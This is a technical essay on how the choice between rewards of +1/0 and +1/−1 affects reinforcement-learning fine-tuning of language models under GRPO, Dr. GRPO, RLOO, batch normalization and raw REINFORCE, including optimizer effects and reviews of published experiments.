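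The remaining difference is small compared with the noise from the grader. When the same grader scored the same responses twice, the two updates pointed more than 90 degrees apart in 3.5 per cent of the groups that the filter accepted and 11.8 per cent of those it rejected. Rescaling the rewards never moved the average direction by more than about two degrees.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so two updates that point in the same direction score 1 even if one is twice as long as the other. It would therefore miss the doubling we would expect if the code failed to divide by the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues also plotted the differences between individual advantages before and after each change. The differences clustered around zero, which would not happen if the advantages had doubled.

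### A training comparison that disagrees

Liu, Liu and colleagues compared rewards of 0 and 1 with rewards of −1 and 1 in full training runs in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (section 4.1.1 of the first version, August 2025). They used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which had been pretrained but not tuned further. Each training step used 128 mathematics problems with eight responses to each, and the researchers tracked accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

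One paper tested group-level and batch-level normalization with rewards of 0 and 1 and with rewards of −1 and 1. Group-level normalization worked well with both pairs, as the algebra predicts. Batch-level normalization worked much better with −1 and 1. The paper concludes that batch-level normalization gives more stable improvement when the reward scale is large.

The batch-level result is surprising because the paper's own formula removes the endpoints. For a batch of $N$ prompts with $K$ responses each, it is

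$$A_i^{\text{batch}}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{NK})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{NK})}.$$

This is the GRPO calculation with the whole batch in place of the group, so the earlier proof still applies. If every reward in the batch becomes $\alpha r_i+\beta$, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ throughout, the advantages stay the same. Unlike group normalization, batch normalization cancels only a change that is the same for every prompt, so raising the rewards for only some prompts does affect the update. This difference doesn't matter here because Liu and colleagues changed the rewards for all prompts at once.

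The constant in the denominator does not support the explanation either. Even if only one response in the whole batch were wrong, a constant of $10^{-4}$ would make the advantages under the two conventions differ by less than 0.2 per cent.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward scale changes the standard deviation and thereby the strength of the normalization. Moving from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 does double the standard deviation, but it also doubles every reward's distance from the mean, so the advantages don't change. Their argument is stronger for batches that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, where dividing by a small standard deviation produces large advantages. If 95 per cent of a batch is correct, each wrong response gets an advantage of −4.36 under both conventions, so this effect can't explain why one did better.

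To test their idea, they removed the division by the standard deviation from batch-level normalization. This improved training on easy problems, where the spread of rewards soon became small, but made little difference on hard ones. The result is useful evidence about whether to divide, but it doesn't test whether the choice between +1/0 and +1/−1 matters when the code does divide.

Liu and colleagues removed the subsection with the endpoint comparison from the two revised versions they posted on 24 and 27 October 2025. The subsection that followed it still begins by referring to what "the previous section" found about reward scale, and the list of contributions still repeats the conclusion, with two question marks where the section number should be. They may have removed the comparison because of a problem with the result, or to save space. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Tricks or Traps?*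 (2026), with an abstract that doesn't mention reward endpoints.

### What could have caused the difference?

Chance is one possible explanation. The published settings list a single random seed, but fixing the seed doesn't make two large training runs identical. The earlier argument that +1/0 and +1/−1 produce the same model left out rounding. A change in the last digit of a probability can change which token the model samples, and the rest of the response then differs. If responses average 1,000 tokens, a run of 500 steps with 1,024 responses per step samples about half a billion tokens. If rounding changed only one token in ten million, it would still change about fifty of them, and each changed response would slightly alter the model that generates the next batch. The settings also turn on a form of asynchronous generation, in which the order of the work can vary from run to run.

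Such small differences are more likely to grow into large ones when training is unstable. Wang reports an extreme case, in which an agent with 8 billion parameters was trained with an additional loss to predict its observations. Of three runs that differed only in seed, two collapsed and the third gave the best result of any run that used the real prediction signal. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the unstable arm was the one with batch-level normalization and rewards of 0 and 1, so a second run of that arm might have looked quite different.

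Another possible explanation is that the training code doesn't match the formula. The paper contains a small sign of this kind of mismatch. When Liu and colleagues describe removing the standard deviation, they call the remaining mean a batch-level one, but their formula averages over the $K$ responses to a single prompt. If the batch-level code skipped the division, or divided by something other than the batch's standard deviation, rewards of −1 and 1 would have produced larger updates than rewards of 0 and 1. This would fit the results, since an error only in the batch-level code would not affect group-level normalization.

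A rule applied before normalization could also break the equality. Suppose the code gives a reward of 0 to any response that exceeds the length limit. Under +1/0, that is the same reward as for a wrong answer. Under +1/−1, it is a third value halfway between right and wrong, so no shift and rescaling turns one set of rewards into the other. In a group with three correct responses, four wrong ones and one overlong one, the overlong response has an advantage of −0.775 under +1/0 and +0.135 under +1/−1. Training would therefore discourage overlong responses under +1/0 and encourage them under +1/−1. This example is hypothetical, and such a rule would also affect group-level normalization, so it is a poorer fit to what Liu and colleagues observed.

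Their discussion of the result also mentions a value function, which is another name for a critic. A critic could make the endpoints matter, because it must learn to predict the new rewards. But the description of the experiments and the settings both list REINFORCE as the advantage estimator, so a critic probably wasn't involved. A KL penalty is even less likely to have played a role, since its strength was set to zero.

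I̶t would take more than the published accuracy curves to choose between chance and a fault in the code.

### Testing the two conventions on the same responses

An experiment that takes much less compute than a training run can distinguish between these explanations. It uses one saved batch of responses, the checker's marks and the model that is about to train on them. Rewards are assigned twice, once as +1/0 and once as +1/−1, and both sets are passed through the training code that computes advantages. The gradient is then computed from each set without updating the model.

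The advantages should match response by response, apart from the effect of the constant in the denominator. With verl's default settings, the difference should be below two parts in a million for every mixed group of eight. A larger difference means that something between the checker and the advantage treats the two conventions differently, and the responses with the largest differences can help locate it. The saved batch should therefore include the awkward cases: uniform groups, responses that ran past the length limit and, if the code permits them, groups of one.

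Comparing the gradients requires both the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths, because code that centres the rewards without dividing by their standard deviation would give an angle of zero but a ratio of two. Computing the +1/0 gradient twice gives a baseline for numerical noise, much as Huang and colleagues included a case with unchanged rewards. If the advantages agree but the gradients differ by more than this baseline, the reward must be entering the loss in some other way.

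To check the batch-level result of Liu and colleagues, one could run their code on a single stored batch of 1,024 responses and see whether the two pairs of rewards give different advantages. If both the advantages and the gradients match, the gap between the two accuracy curves came from the way the runs happened to diverge. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

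## What changes when advantages are centred but not divided by the group's standard deviation?

If the training code subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as RLOO and Dr. GRPO do, switching from +1/0 to +1/−1 doubles every advantage. Whether this changes the trained model depends mostly on the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter updates. Plain gradient descent takes a step twice as long. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, cancels nearly all of the difference, but only under conditions that real training runs often don't meet.

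### What centring leaves behind

As before, let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\hat p$ be the share of correct responses in the group. The Dr. GRPO advantage is

$$A=(a-b)(c-\hat p),$$

and the RLOO advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times as large. The lower endpoint $b$ no longer appears by itself, so shifting both rewards has no effect. The reward gap $a-b$ remains. For a group of eight with three correct responses, the advantages of a correct and a wrong response are:

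| Rewards | Reward gap | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +0.714 / −0.429 |
| 0 / −1 | 1 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +0.714 / −0.429 |
| +1 / −1 | 2 | +1.25 / −0.75 | +1.429 / −0.857 |
| 10 / 0 | 10 | +6.25 / −3.75 | +7.143 / −4.286 |

Using −1 instead of 0 for incorrect responses doubles the penalty for mistakes, but it also doubles the encouragement for correct responses. The advantages in each group still sum to zero, and groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect still contribute nothing.

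The same factor of two applies to every response to every prompt. GRPO's clipping preserves this factor because the clipped term scales in proportion to the advantage. The gradient for the whole batch therefore keeps its direction and becomes exactly twice as long.

### Why does Dr. GRPO leave out the division?

Reinforcement learning code has long normalized advantages, but usually across a whole batch, so that every question shares one divisor. GRPO divides each question's advantages by the standard deviation of that question's group, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects to this difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by response length, which leaves the ordinary policy gradient of expected reward, with the group mean as the baseline.

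The paper tested the two changes together by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with rewards of 1 and 0. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The paper attributes the growth to the length division, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of removing the standard-deviation division.

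In a group that splits seven to one, only the response whose reward differs from the rest gets a large advantage. The average magnitude of the advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses a seven-to-one group to illustrate the difficulty bias, but it goes too far in concluding that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts whose responses are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, and the least to prompts whose responses are evenly split.

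### How much does each prompt count?

Bay and Yearick work out the effect of the division exactly in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$, and let $\bar u_+$ and $\bar u_-$ be its averages over the correct and the wrong responses in a group. With the centred advantages from above, the update is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iu_i=(a-b)\,\hat p(1-\hat p)\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-).$$

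Dividing by the group's standard deviation, $(a-b)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, turns this into the GRPO update,

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-).$$

Bay and Yearick prove both formulas for rewards of 1 and 0 and call the GRPO version the group-standard-deviation identity. Using rewards of $a$ and $b$ instead only multiplies the centred update by $a-b$. The formulas describe one on-policy group, before clipping and length averaging.

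The GRPO and Dr. GRPO updates both point from the wrong responses toward the correct ones, but they weight each group's contrast differently. GRPO weights it by the standard deviation of the group's 0/1 correctness marks, while Dr. GRPO uses the variance of those marks multiplied by the reward gap.

| Correct responses out of eight | GRPO, any endpoints | Dr. GRPO, 1/0 | Dr. GRPO, +1/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
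| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 0.219 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

A group split evenly between correct and incorrect answers has the largest weight with or without the division. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the weights less unequal: a group split seven to one has 66 per cent of the weight of an even split under GRPO, and 44 per cent under Dr. GRPO. Changing the rewards from +1/0 to +1/−1 doubles the Dr. GRPO weights but doesn't change these proportions. If all prompts use the same pair of rewards, the choice of pair therefore can't shift weight between easy and hard prompts.

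To see how much the flattening matters on real problems, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems, each with a pass rate measured from 64 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For very large groups, they calculate that GRPO puts 24.7 per cent of its total weight on problems with pass rates below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent for Dr. GRPO. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the figures are much closer, at 17.0 per cent for GRPO and 14.3 per cent for Dr. GRPO, because so many groups at the extremes are all correct or all wrong and therefore get no weight.

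In that simulation, a single adjustable number set the pass rate of each of 6,000 prompts. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 99 per cent under GRPO and 88 per cent under Dr. GRPO. If both methods used the same learning rate, part of this gap comes from step size. With the simulation's rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO's weights are two to three times as large as Dr. GRPO's for every mixed group in the table. Rewards of +1 and −1 would have doubled Dr. GRPO's steps and probably narrowed the gap.

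### The optimizer and the factor of two

Plain gradient descent changes the parameters by the gradient times the learning rate, so doubling the gradient has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Switching a Dr. GRPO run from +1/0 to +1/−1 doubles the gradient, and halving the learning rate can restore the original run. Someone who doesn't halve it may attribute the effects of a higher learning rate to the choice of rewards.

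AdamW behaves differently because it measures each gradient against the recent past. For every parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

Both start at zero. AdamW corrects for that start by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. It then moves the parameter by

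$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (This constant belongs to the optimizer and is separate from the one in GRPO's denominator.)

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a constant rescaling of the reward drops out of this step. Suppose every gradient becomes $\varphi$ times as large, starting with the first. Then $m_1$ is $\varphi$ times as large, because $m_0$ is zero. If $m_{t-1}$ is $\varphi$ times as large, so are both terms in the sum for $m_t$, and by induction the same holds at every step. Since $v$ averages squares, it grows by $\varphi^2$. The corrections for the zero start depend only on the step number. The new step is therefore

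$$\eta\,\frac{\varphi\,\hat m_t}{\varphi\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}=\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon/\varphi}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, multiplying every gradient in the run by $\varphi$ doesn't change AdamW's gradient-based update. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, doesn't use the gradient, so it is also unaffected. With $\varphi=2$, Dr. GRPO and RLOO therefore train almost the same model under +1/0 and +1/−1. GRPO cancels the factor separately for each group when it computes advantages. With Dr. GRPO and RLOO, the optimizer cancels it, but only if every gradient in the run shares the same factor.

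The proof requires $\hat v_t$ to be nonzero and $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than $\varphi\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. Fontana and colleagues point out that PyTorch sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$ by default but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, and that papers often don't report the value. The difference can matter because, by a rough calculation, a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 7 billion parameters has entries of about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, barely larger than $10^{-5}$. The table gives the increase in step size when the rewards change from +1/0 to +1/−1.

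| Gradient length under +1/0 | Increase with $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ | Increase with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 81% |

With AdamW's default constant, the two reward conventions are still practically the same. With the larger constant, AdamW starts to behave like plain gradient descent, and most of the factor-of-two difference in gradient size can carry over to the updates.

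### How the factor comes back

Many training programs limit the length of the gradient before they pass it to the optimizer. If the gradient is longer than the limit, the program shortens it to exactly that length. This gradient-norm clipping is a different operation from GRPO's clipping of probability ratios, and it treats the two conventions differently. With a limit of 1, three steps might look like this:

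| Gradient length under +1/0 | After the limit | Gradient length under +1/−1 | After the limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

AdamW can cancel a constant ratio of 2 between the two runs' gradients, but not a ratio that varies between 1 and 2 because of clipping. With AdamW, training with +1/−1 and a clipping limit of 1 is equivalent to training with +1/0 and a limit of 0.5, so the steps with the largest gradients have less influence than they would with +1/0 and a limit of 1. Doubling the limit along with the reward gap removes this difference. The difference is also absent if the gradient never reaches the limit, or if it exceeds the limit at every step in both runs. In the latter case, even plain gradient descent gives identical updates, because clipping rescales every gradient to the same length and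 preserves only its direction.

An entropy bonus brings the factor back in another way. It is an extra term in the objective that rewards the model for keeping its choice of tokens varied, so that it doesn't settle too early on one way of answering. Write $g$ for the correctness gradient under +1/0, $h$ for the gradient of the entropy and $\lambda$ for the strength of the bonus. With a general reward gap the total is

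$$(a-b)\,g+\lambda h=(a-b)\left(g+\frac{\lambda}{a-b}\,h\right).$$

AdamW removes the factor outside the bracket but not the one inside. Changing from +1/0 to +1/−1 halves the effective strength of the bonus, and a designer who wants to keep the old balance must double $\lambda$. In GRPO the correctness gradient doesn't depend on the gap, so $\lambda$ keeps its meaning. (A KL penalty is also an extra term, and the same reasoning applies to it.)

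The strength of an entropy bonus can be hard to set even when the reward endpoints stay fixed. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and a fixed bonus coefficient, in which entropy fell when the training data contained only mathematics but exploded when it also included programming problems. Mistral dropped the bonus and kept the model's answers varied by raising the upper clipping bound instead. The experiment didn't vary the reward gap, but with a balance this delicate, accidentally halving the bonus could plausibly decide how a run turns out.

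AdamW also fails to cancel a change of scale partway through training, for example when someone resumes a run from a checkpoint with a different reward convention. The two running averages forget the past at different speeds. With the common settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, $m$ adjusts to a new scale within a few dozen steps, while $v$ needs a few thousand. If the gradient is otherwise constant, then $n$ steps after the reward gap doubles, AdamW's steps are longer by a factor of

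$$\frac{2-0.9^{\,n}}{\sqrt{4-3\times0.999^{\,n}}}.$$

This rises to about 1.88 after 35 steps and is still 1.35 after 500. Many reinforcement learning runs last only a few hundred steps, so a switch partway through can act like a higher learning rate for the rest of the run.

### Dividing by the batch's standard deviation

A hybrid approach subtracts each group's own mean and then divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. If all prompts use the same endpoints, doubling the reward gap doubles both the centred rewards and the divisor, so the advantages stay the same, as they do under full batch standardization. Because this cancellation happens before the gradient reaches the optimizer, the size of the gap has no effect even with gradient clipping or an entropy bonus. The hybrid also avoids GRPO's reweighting of easy and hard prompts, since all prompts share one divisor.

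Implementations differ in which standard deviation they use. According to the *REINFORCE++* page in the ms-swift documentation, the library's GRPO setting with batch scaling uses the standard deviation of the raw rewards, while its REINFORCE++ setting uses the standard deviation of the rewards after subtracting each group's mean. For their photograph agents, Lin and colleagues divide by the batch-wide root mean square of RLOO-style advantages, which equals the standard deviation because those advantages average zero.

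If advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the raw rewards across the batch, using different endpoints for different prompts can change the size of the advantages, even when the reward gap is the same. Suppose half of a batch consists of mathematics problems with rewards of 1 and 0, the other half consists of programming problems with rewards of 0 and −1, and three responses in eight are correct in every group. The centred rewards are the same in both halves, but the average raw reward differs by 1. This difference raises the standard deviation of the raw rewards from 0.48 to 0.70, which shrinks all the advantages by about 30 per cent. The standard deviation of the centred rewards stays at 0.48, so dividing by that instead avoids the shrinkage.

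### Two conventions in one batch

No single divisor can correct for reward gaps that differ within a batch. Such differences could arise by accident when someone combines two existing recipes, since *DAPO* scores answers +1/−1 and *DeepSeek-R1* scores them 1/0. For example, a batch might be half mathematics scored +1/−1 and half code scored 1/0, again with three correct responses in every group of eight. The table shows the advantages of a correct and a wrong response in this batch under each divisor.

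| Divisor after subtracting the group mean | Mathematics, +1/−1 | Code, 1/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.291 / −0.775 | +1.291 / −0.775 |
| None (Dr. GRPO) | +1.250 / −0.750 | +0.625 / −0.375 |
| Batch standard deviation, centred rewards | +1.633 / −0.980 | +0.816 / −0.490 |
| Batch standard deviation, raw rewards | +1.512 / −0.907 | +0.756 / −0.454 |

Except under GRPO, a mathematics response has twice the advantage of a code response with the same mark. The pass rates are equal, so the difference comes only from the reward gap. Mathematics makes up half the batch but receives two thirds of the total weight. The model may then learn mathematics faster than code, and when an update helps one and hurts the other, it is more likely to help mathematics.

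AdamW can't correct this imbalance, because rescaling the whole gradient doesn't change its direction. If $g_M$ and $g_C$ are the gradients from mathematics and code under a common 1/0 convention, the mixed batch produces a multiple of $2g_M+g_C$, which generally points in a different direction from $g_M+g_C$. Giving both kinds of problem the same reward gap before computing advantages fixes this. *Magistral*, which uses the hybrid method, adds 0.9 both for a correct mathematics answer and for a program that passes its tests.

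A designer who wants mathematics to count double should set an explicit weight for each kind of problem. If the doubling instead comes from scoring wrong mathematics answers −1 rather than 0, a later reader could mistake that choice for a harmless convention.

### How much does the divisor matter in practice?

*Magistral* compares three versions of the advantage, all of which subtract the group mean. One divides by the group's standard deviation, one divides by the standard deviation of a minibatch (the responses used in one optimizer step), and one doesn't divide. The paper reports no significant difference in benchmark performance or in the growth of response length, and Mistral chose the minibatch version.

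This null result is indirect evidence about the choice between +1/0 and +1/−1. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong marks is never more than one half. With a reward gap of 0.9, and ignoring the small extra rewards for things like language, removing the division makes each group's update less than half as large. That changes the scale more than switching between +1/0 and +1/−1 does, so if it had no visible effect on the results, the switch probably wouldn't have either. Mistral had also filtered its problems for difficulty, dropping those that a model never solved or solved too often. Groups of similar difficulty have similar standard deviations, so dividing by them changes the groups' relative weights little.

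Other comparisons did find differences, but the best divisor varied between them. Liu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models on easy and hard problems, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy than dividing by the group's. They attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. That explanation is doubtful if the optimizer was AdamW, which cancels a constant reduction in gradient size. The benefit would then have to come from the different weights on individual prompts, or from changes of scale during the run.

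In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics. They kept the sampling procedure, group mean and optimizer the same and ran each method with three seeds. They used the learning rate that worked best for the method without division, which if anything favoured that method.

| Divisor | Easier training problems | Harder training problems | Separate benchmark (MATH level 2) |
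|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The gaps appeared only after about 100 steps, when the pass rates of different problems had spread apart. In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model could solve 68 per cent of its training problems before training began. The three methods finished within a point of one another, at 85.9, 85.4 and 86.1 per cent in the order of the table.

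Ge and colleagues attribute the second result partly to how few problems still produced mixed groups and to those problems' similar pass rates. They also point to AdamW and the group size. AdamW absorbs any constant scale the methods have in common, so only the relative weight of different prompts can matter. In a mixed group of eight, between one eighth and seven eighths of the responses are correct, so dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the centred advantages by between 2.0 and 3.0. The division can therefore change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. Mixing +1/−1 and 1/0 rewards in a batch without this division changes it by a factor of 2.

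## What happens when no group mean is subtracted?

In raw REINFORCE, a wrong answer contributes nothing to the update if its reward is 0 and becomes less likely if its reward is −1. When the responses come from the current policy, this difference averages out, except that +1/−1 doubles the expected update and changes the amount of noise. When the responses come from an older model, the difference doesn't average out, and the two reward schemes train the model toward different goals.

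### The same direction on average

For on-policy responses, the expected raw update is the gradient of the expected reward, with one term from the correct responses and one from the wrong ones:

$$\mathbb E\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=a\,\nabla_\theta p+b\,\nabla_\theta(1-p)=(a-b)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

When no group mean is subtracted, the expected update depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Under +1/0, the correct responses contribute the whole update, $\nabla_\theta p$. Under +1/−1, the wrong responses contribute the same amount again, which doubles the update. Rewarding correct responses with 0 and wrong ones with −1 would train on mistakes alone, yet give the same expected update as +1/0.

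Individual updates do depend on the shift. Take a model with one parameter $\theta$ and two possible responses, a correct one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the correct response and $-p$ for the wrong one. A single sample then gives a gradient estimate of $a(1-p)$ with probability $p$ and $-bp$ with probability $1-p$. The variance of this estimate is

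$$p(1-p)\,\big[a(1-p)+bp\big]^2.$$

Doubling the gap between the two rewards doubles the average gradient estimate and quadruples its variance, so a fair comparison keeps the gap at 1. The variance is then $p(1-p)^3$ for rewards of 1 and 0, and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2/4$ for rewards of +½ and −½, which are +1/−1 at half scale.

| Pass rate | Expected gradient | Variance, 1/0 | Variance, +½/−½ | Variance, 0/−1 |
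|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0729 | 0.0144 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0117 | 0.0117 | 0.1055 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.0144 | 0.0729 |

Rewards of +1 and −1 give less noisy updates than rewards of 1 and 0 when the pass rate is below 0.75 and noisier ones above it, so neither convention is always better. At a pass rate of 0.1, rewards of 1 and 0 give an update of 0.9 one time in ten and zero otherwise. At a pass rate of 0.9, they give an update of 0.1 nine times in ten, which is close to the average of 0.09.

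One might expect the pass rate itself to be the safest number to subtract. In this example it is a poor choice at the easy end. Subtracting 0.9 from the rewards at a pass rate of 0.9 raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.0576. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, make the general point that even a perfect prediction of the expected reward is neither the best baseline nor sure to reduce the variance. The constant that minimizes the total variance is the average reward weighted by squared gradient length,

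$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[r\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]},$$

which in the two-response example with rewards of 1 and 0 equals $1-p$. For a language model with billions of parameters and many ways of being wrong, someone would have to measure these gradients to know which convention is quieter. Averaging over $N$ independent responses divides both variances by $N$, so the choice matters less with large batches.

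Many implementations divide each response's gradient by the response's length $|y|$, which makes the expected update depend on the reward convention. The expected update becomes the gradient of $\mathbb E[r/|y|]$, so adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb E[1/|y|]$. Rewards of 1 and 0 then favour short correct answers over long correct ones. Rewards of +1 and −1 also favour long wrong answers over short wrong ones, an imbalance that GRPO has under either convention. With raw rewards, the choice of convention therefore affects how long the model's wrong answers become, even on-policy.

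### Groups that are all right or all wrong

Under GRPO, a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong contributes nothing. Without mean subtraction, it can still produce an update, because each response's reward doesn't depend on the others in the group. With either reward scheme, the update makes the responses in an all-correct group more likely. An all-wrong group has no effect with +1/0, but with +1/−1 its responses become less likely.

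That push against failures carries real information on average, even though the group contains no correct answer to imitate. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, work out what it does. Within an all-wrong group, the average gradient of a response's log-probability is $\nabla_\theta\log(1-p)=-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. Multiplying by the reward of −1 and by the probability $(1-p)^G$ of such a group gives

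$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p=\frac1G\,\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^G\big].$$

The bracketed term on the right is pass@$G$, the chance that at least one of $G$ attempts succeeds. For a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of four, all-wrong groups contribute $0.729\,\nabla_\theta p$ of the total $2\,\nabla_\theta p$.

Scoring failures −1 instead of 0 adds no information, since the expected updates have the same direction. The model learns from rare successes under +1/0, and also from frequent failures under +1/−1. When the pass rate is so close to zero that no small change in the parameters affects it, $\nabla_\theta p$ vanishes and neither convention helps on average. Every failure scored −1 still changes the model, but in directions unrelated to getting the answer right.

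### Does it matter whether successes or failures carry the update?

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) classifies advantage formulas by the total weight they put on correct and on wrong responses. Raw rewards of 1 and 0 put weight $p$, the pass rate, on correct responses and none on wrong ones. Raw rewards of +1 and −1 put $p$ on correct responses and $1-p$ on wrong ones, so at a pass rate of 0.1, wrong responses get nine times as much total weight as correct ones.

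The paper's table shows how easy it is to mix up these cases. The table is for rewards of 1 and 0, with a note that other ranges need only a multiplier. Yet the weights listed for REINFORCE, $p$ and $1-p$, belong to +1/−1, and no multiplier turns +1/0 into +1/−1. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training models for reasoning and search advertising, also treats +1/−1 as the standard form of REINFORCE. Readers who see a claim that a method "beats REINFORCE" should therefore check which rewards the comparison used.

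To study the balance, Decugis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They started from rewards minus the group mean and divided only the negative advantages by a number $\delta$. The model's choice of tokens quickly became narrow when failures counted for less. When failures counted for more, the model kept its variety and improved faster at first, but later its reward fell and its answers became less diverse. Up to 90 per cent of the change in its weights, measured by size, was in the output layer, mostly along a single direction.

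These results suggest that raw +1/0, which gives failures no weight, would narrow a model's answers sooner than raw +1/−1, and that +1/−1 carries the opposite risk on hard prompts. This is an extrapolation, because neither raw convention corresponds to a fixed $\delta$. For exact on-policy averages, changing the balance only changes each prompt's weight. The rest of the effect must come from finite samples, clipping or slightly out-of-date responses.

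### The gradient-starvation experiment

Nie and colleagues ran the most striking comparison between raw and group-normalized rewards. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by training a small set of added weights. One arm used the fixed advantage $2r-1$, where $r$ is 1 or 0. That is raw REINFORCE with endpoints of +1 and −1, or equivalently rewards of 1 and 0 with a fixed baseline of ½ and everything doubled. The other arm subtracted the group mean and divided by the group's standard deviation. (The paper calls this second arm DrGRPO, but because of the division it is ordinary group normalization.)

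| Advantage | Accuracy, groups of 4 | Range over seeds | Accuracy, groups of 8 | Range over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2r-1$ | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6 |
| Group-normalized | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2 |

The untrained model scored 25.5 per cent, so it learned almost nothing with group normalization and groups of four. Each average covers seven seeds, except in the arm with $2r-1$ and groups of eight, which had five. The two ranges don't overlap at either group size.

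The paper's explanation is that uniform groups leave the normalized method with too little training signal. In one logged run, 69 per cent of 800 groups were uniform, most of them all wrong. If every prompt had a pass rate of about 0.25, the expected share would be 32 per cent. But pass rates varied between prompts, and the model tended to solve a given problem nearly always or nearly never. Larger groups are less often uniform, which fits the recovery at groups of eight.

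But starvation reduces the average update less than the paper suggests. Nie and colleagues write that the normalized method loses most of the available gradient signal, but they also calculate that at a pass rate of 0.25 its expected update is $1.425\,\nabla_\theta p$, compared with $2\,\nabla_\theta p$ for the fixed advantage. Extending their calculation to all other pass rates gives coefficients between 1.40 and 1.50, even for prompts that the model almost never solves. Mixed groups are rare on those prompts, but their advantages are large enough to make up for the uniform groups. So for each prompt, the two methods' expected updates point in the same direction, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most 1.43.

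The 45-point gap must then come mainly from something other than the average. Noise is a plausible cause because the batches were tiny. The 800 groups covered 200 steps, so each update used four groups, or 16 responses. If 69 per cent of groups are uniform and groups are independent, about 23 per cent of updates under group normalization contain no correctness signal. A run with hundreds of prompts per step would almost never have such an update.

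The starting model scored 25.5 per cent when it always chose the most probable token, but 81.4 per cent on 200 questions when it sampled at random with up to 512 new tokens. It could therefore already solve most of these problems, and part of the training gain may have come from learning to finish an answer and put it in the form the checker expects. The two arms were much closer when measured by sampling, at 93.2 and 85.3 per cent, though this was for only one checkpoint each.

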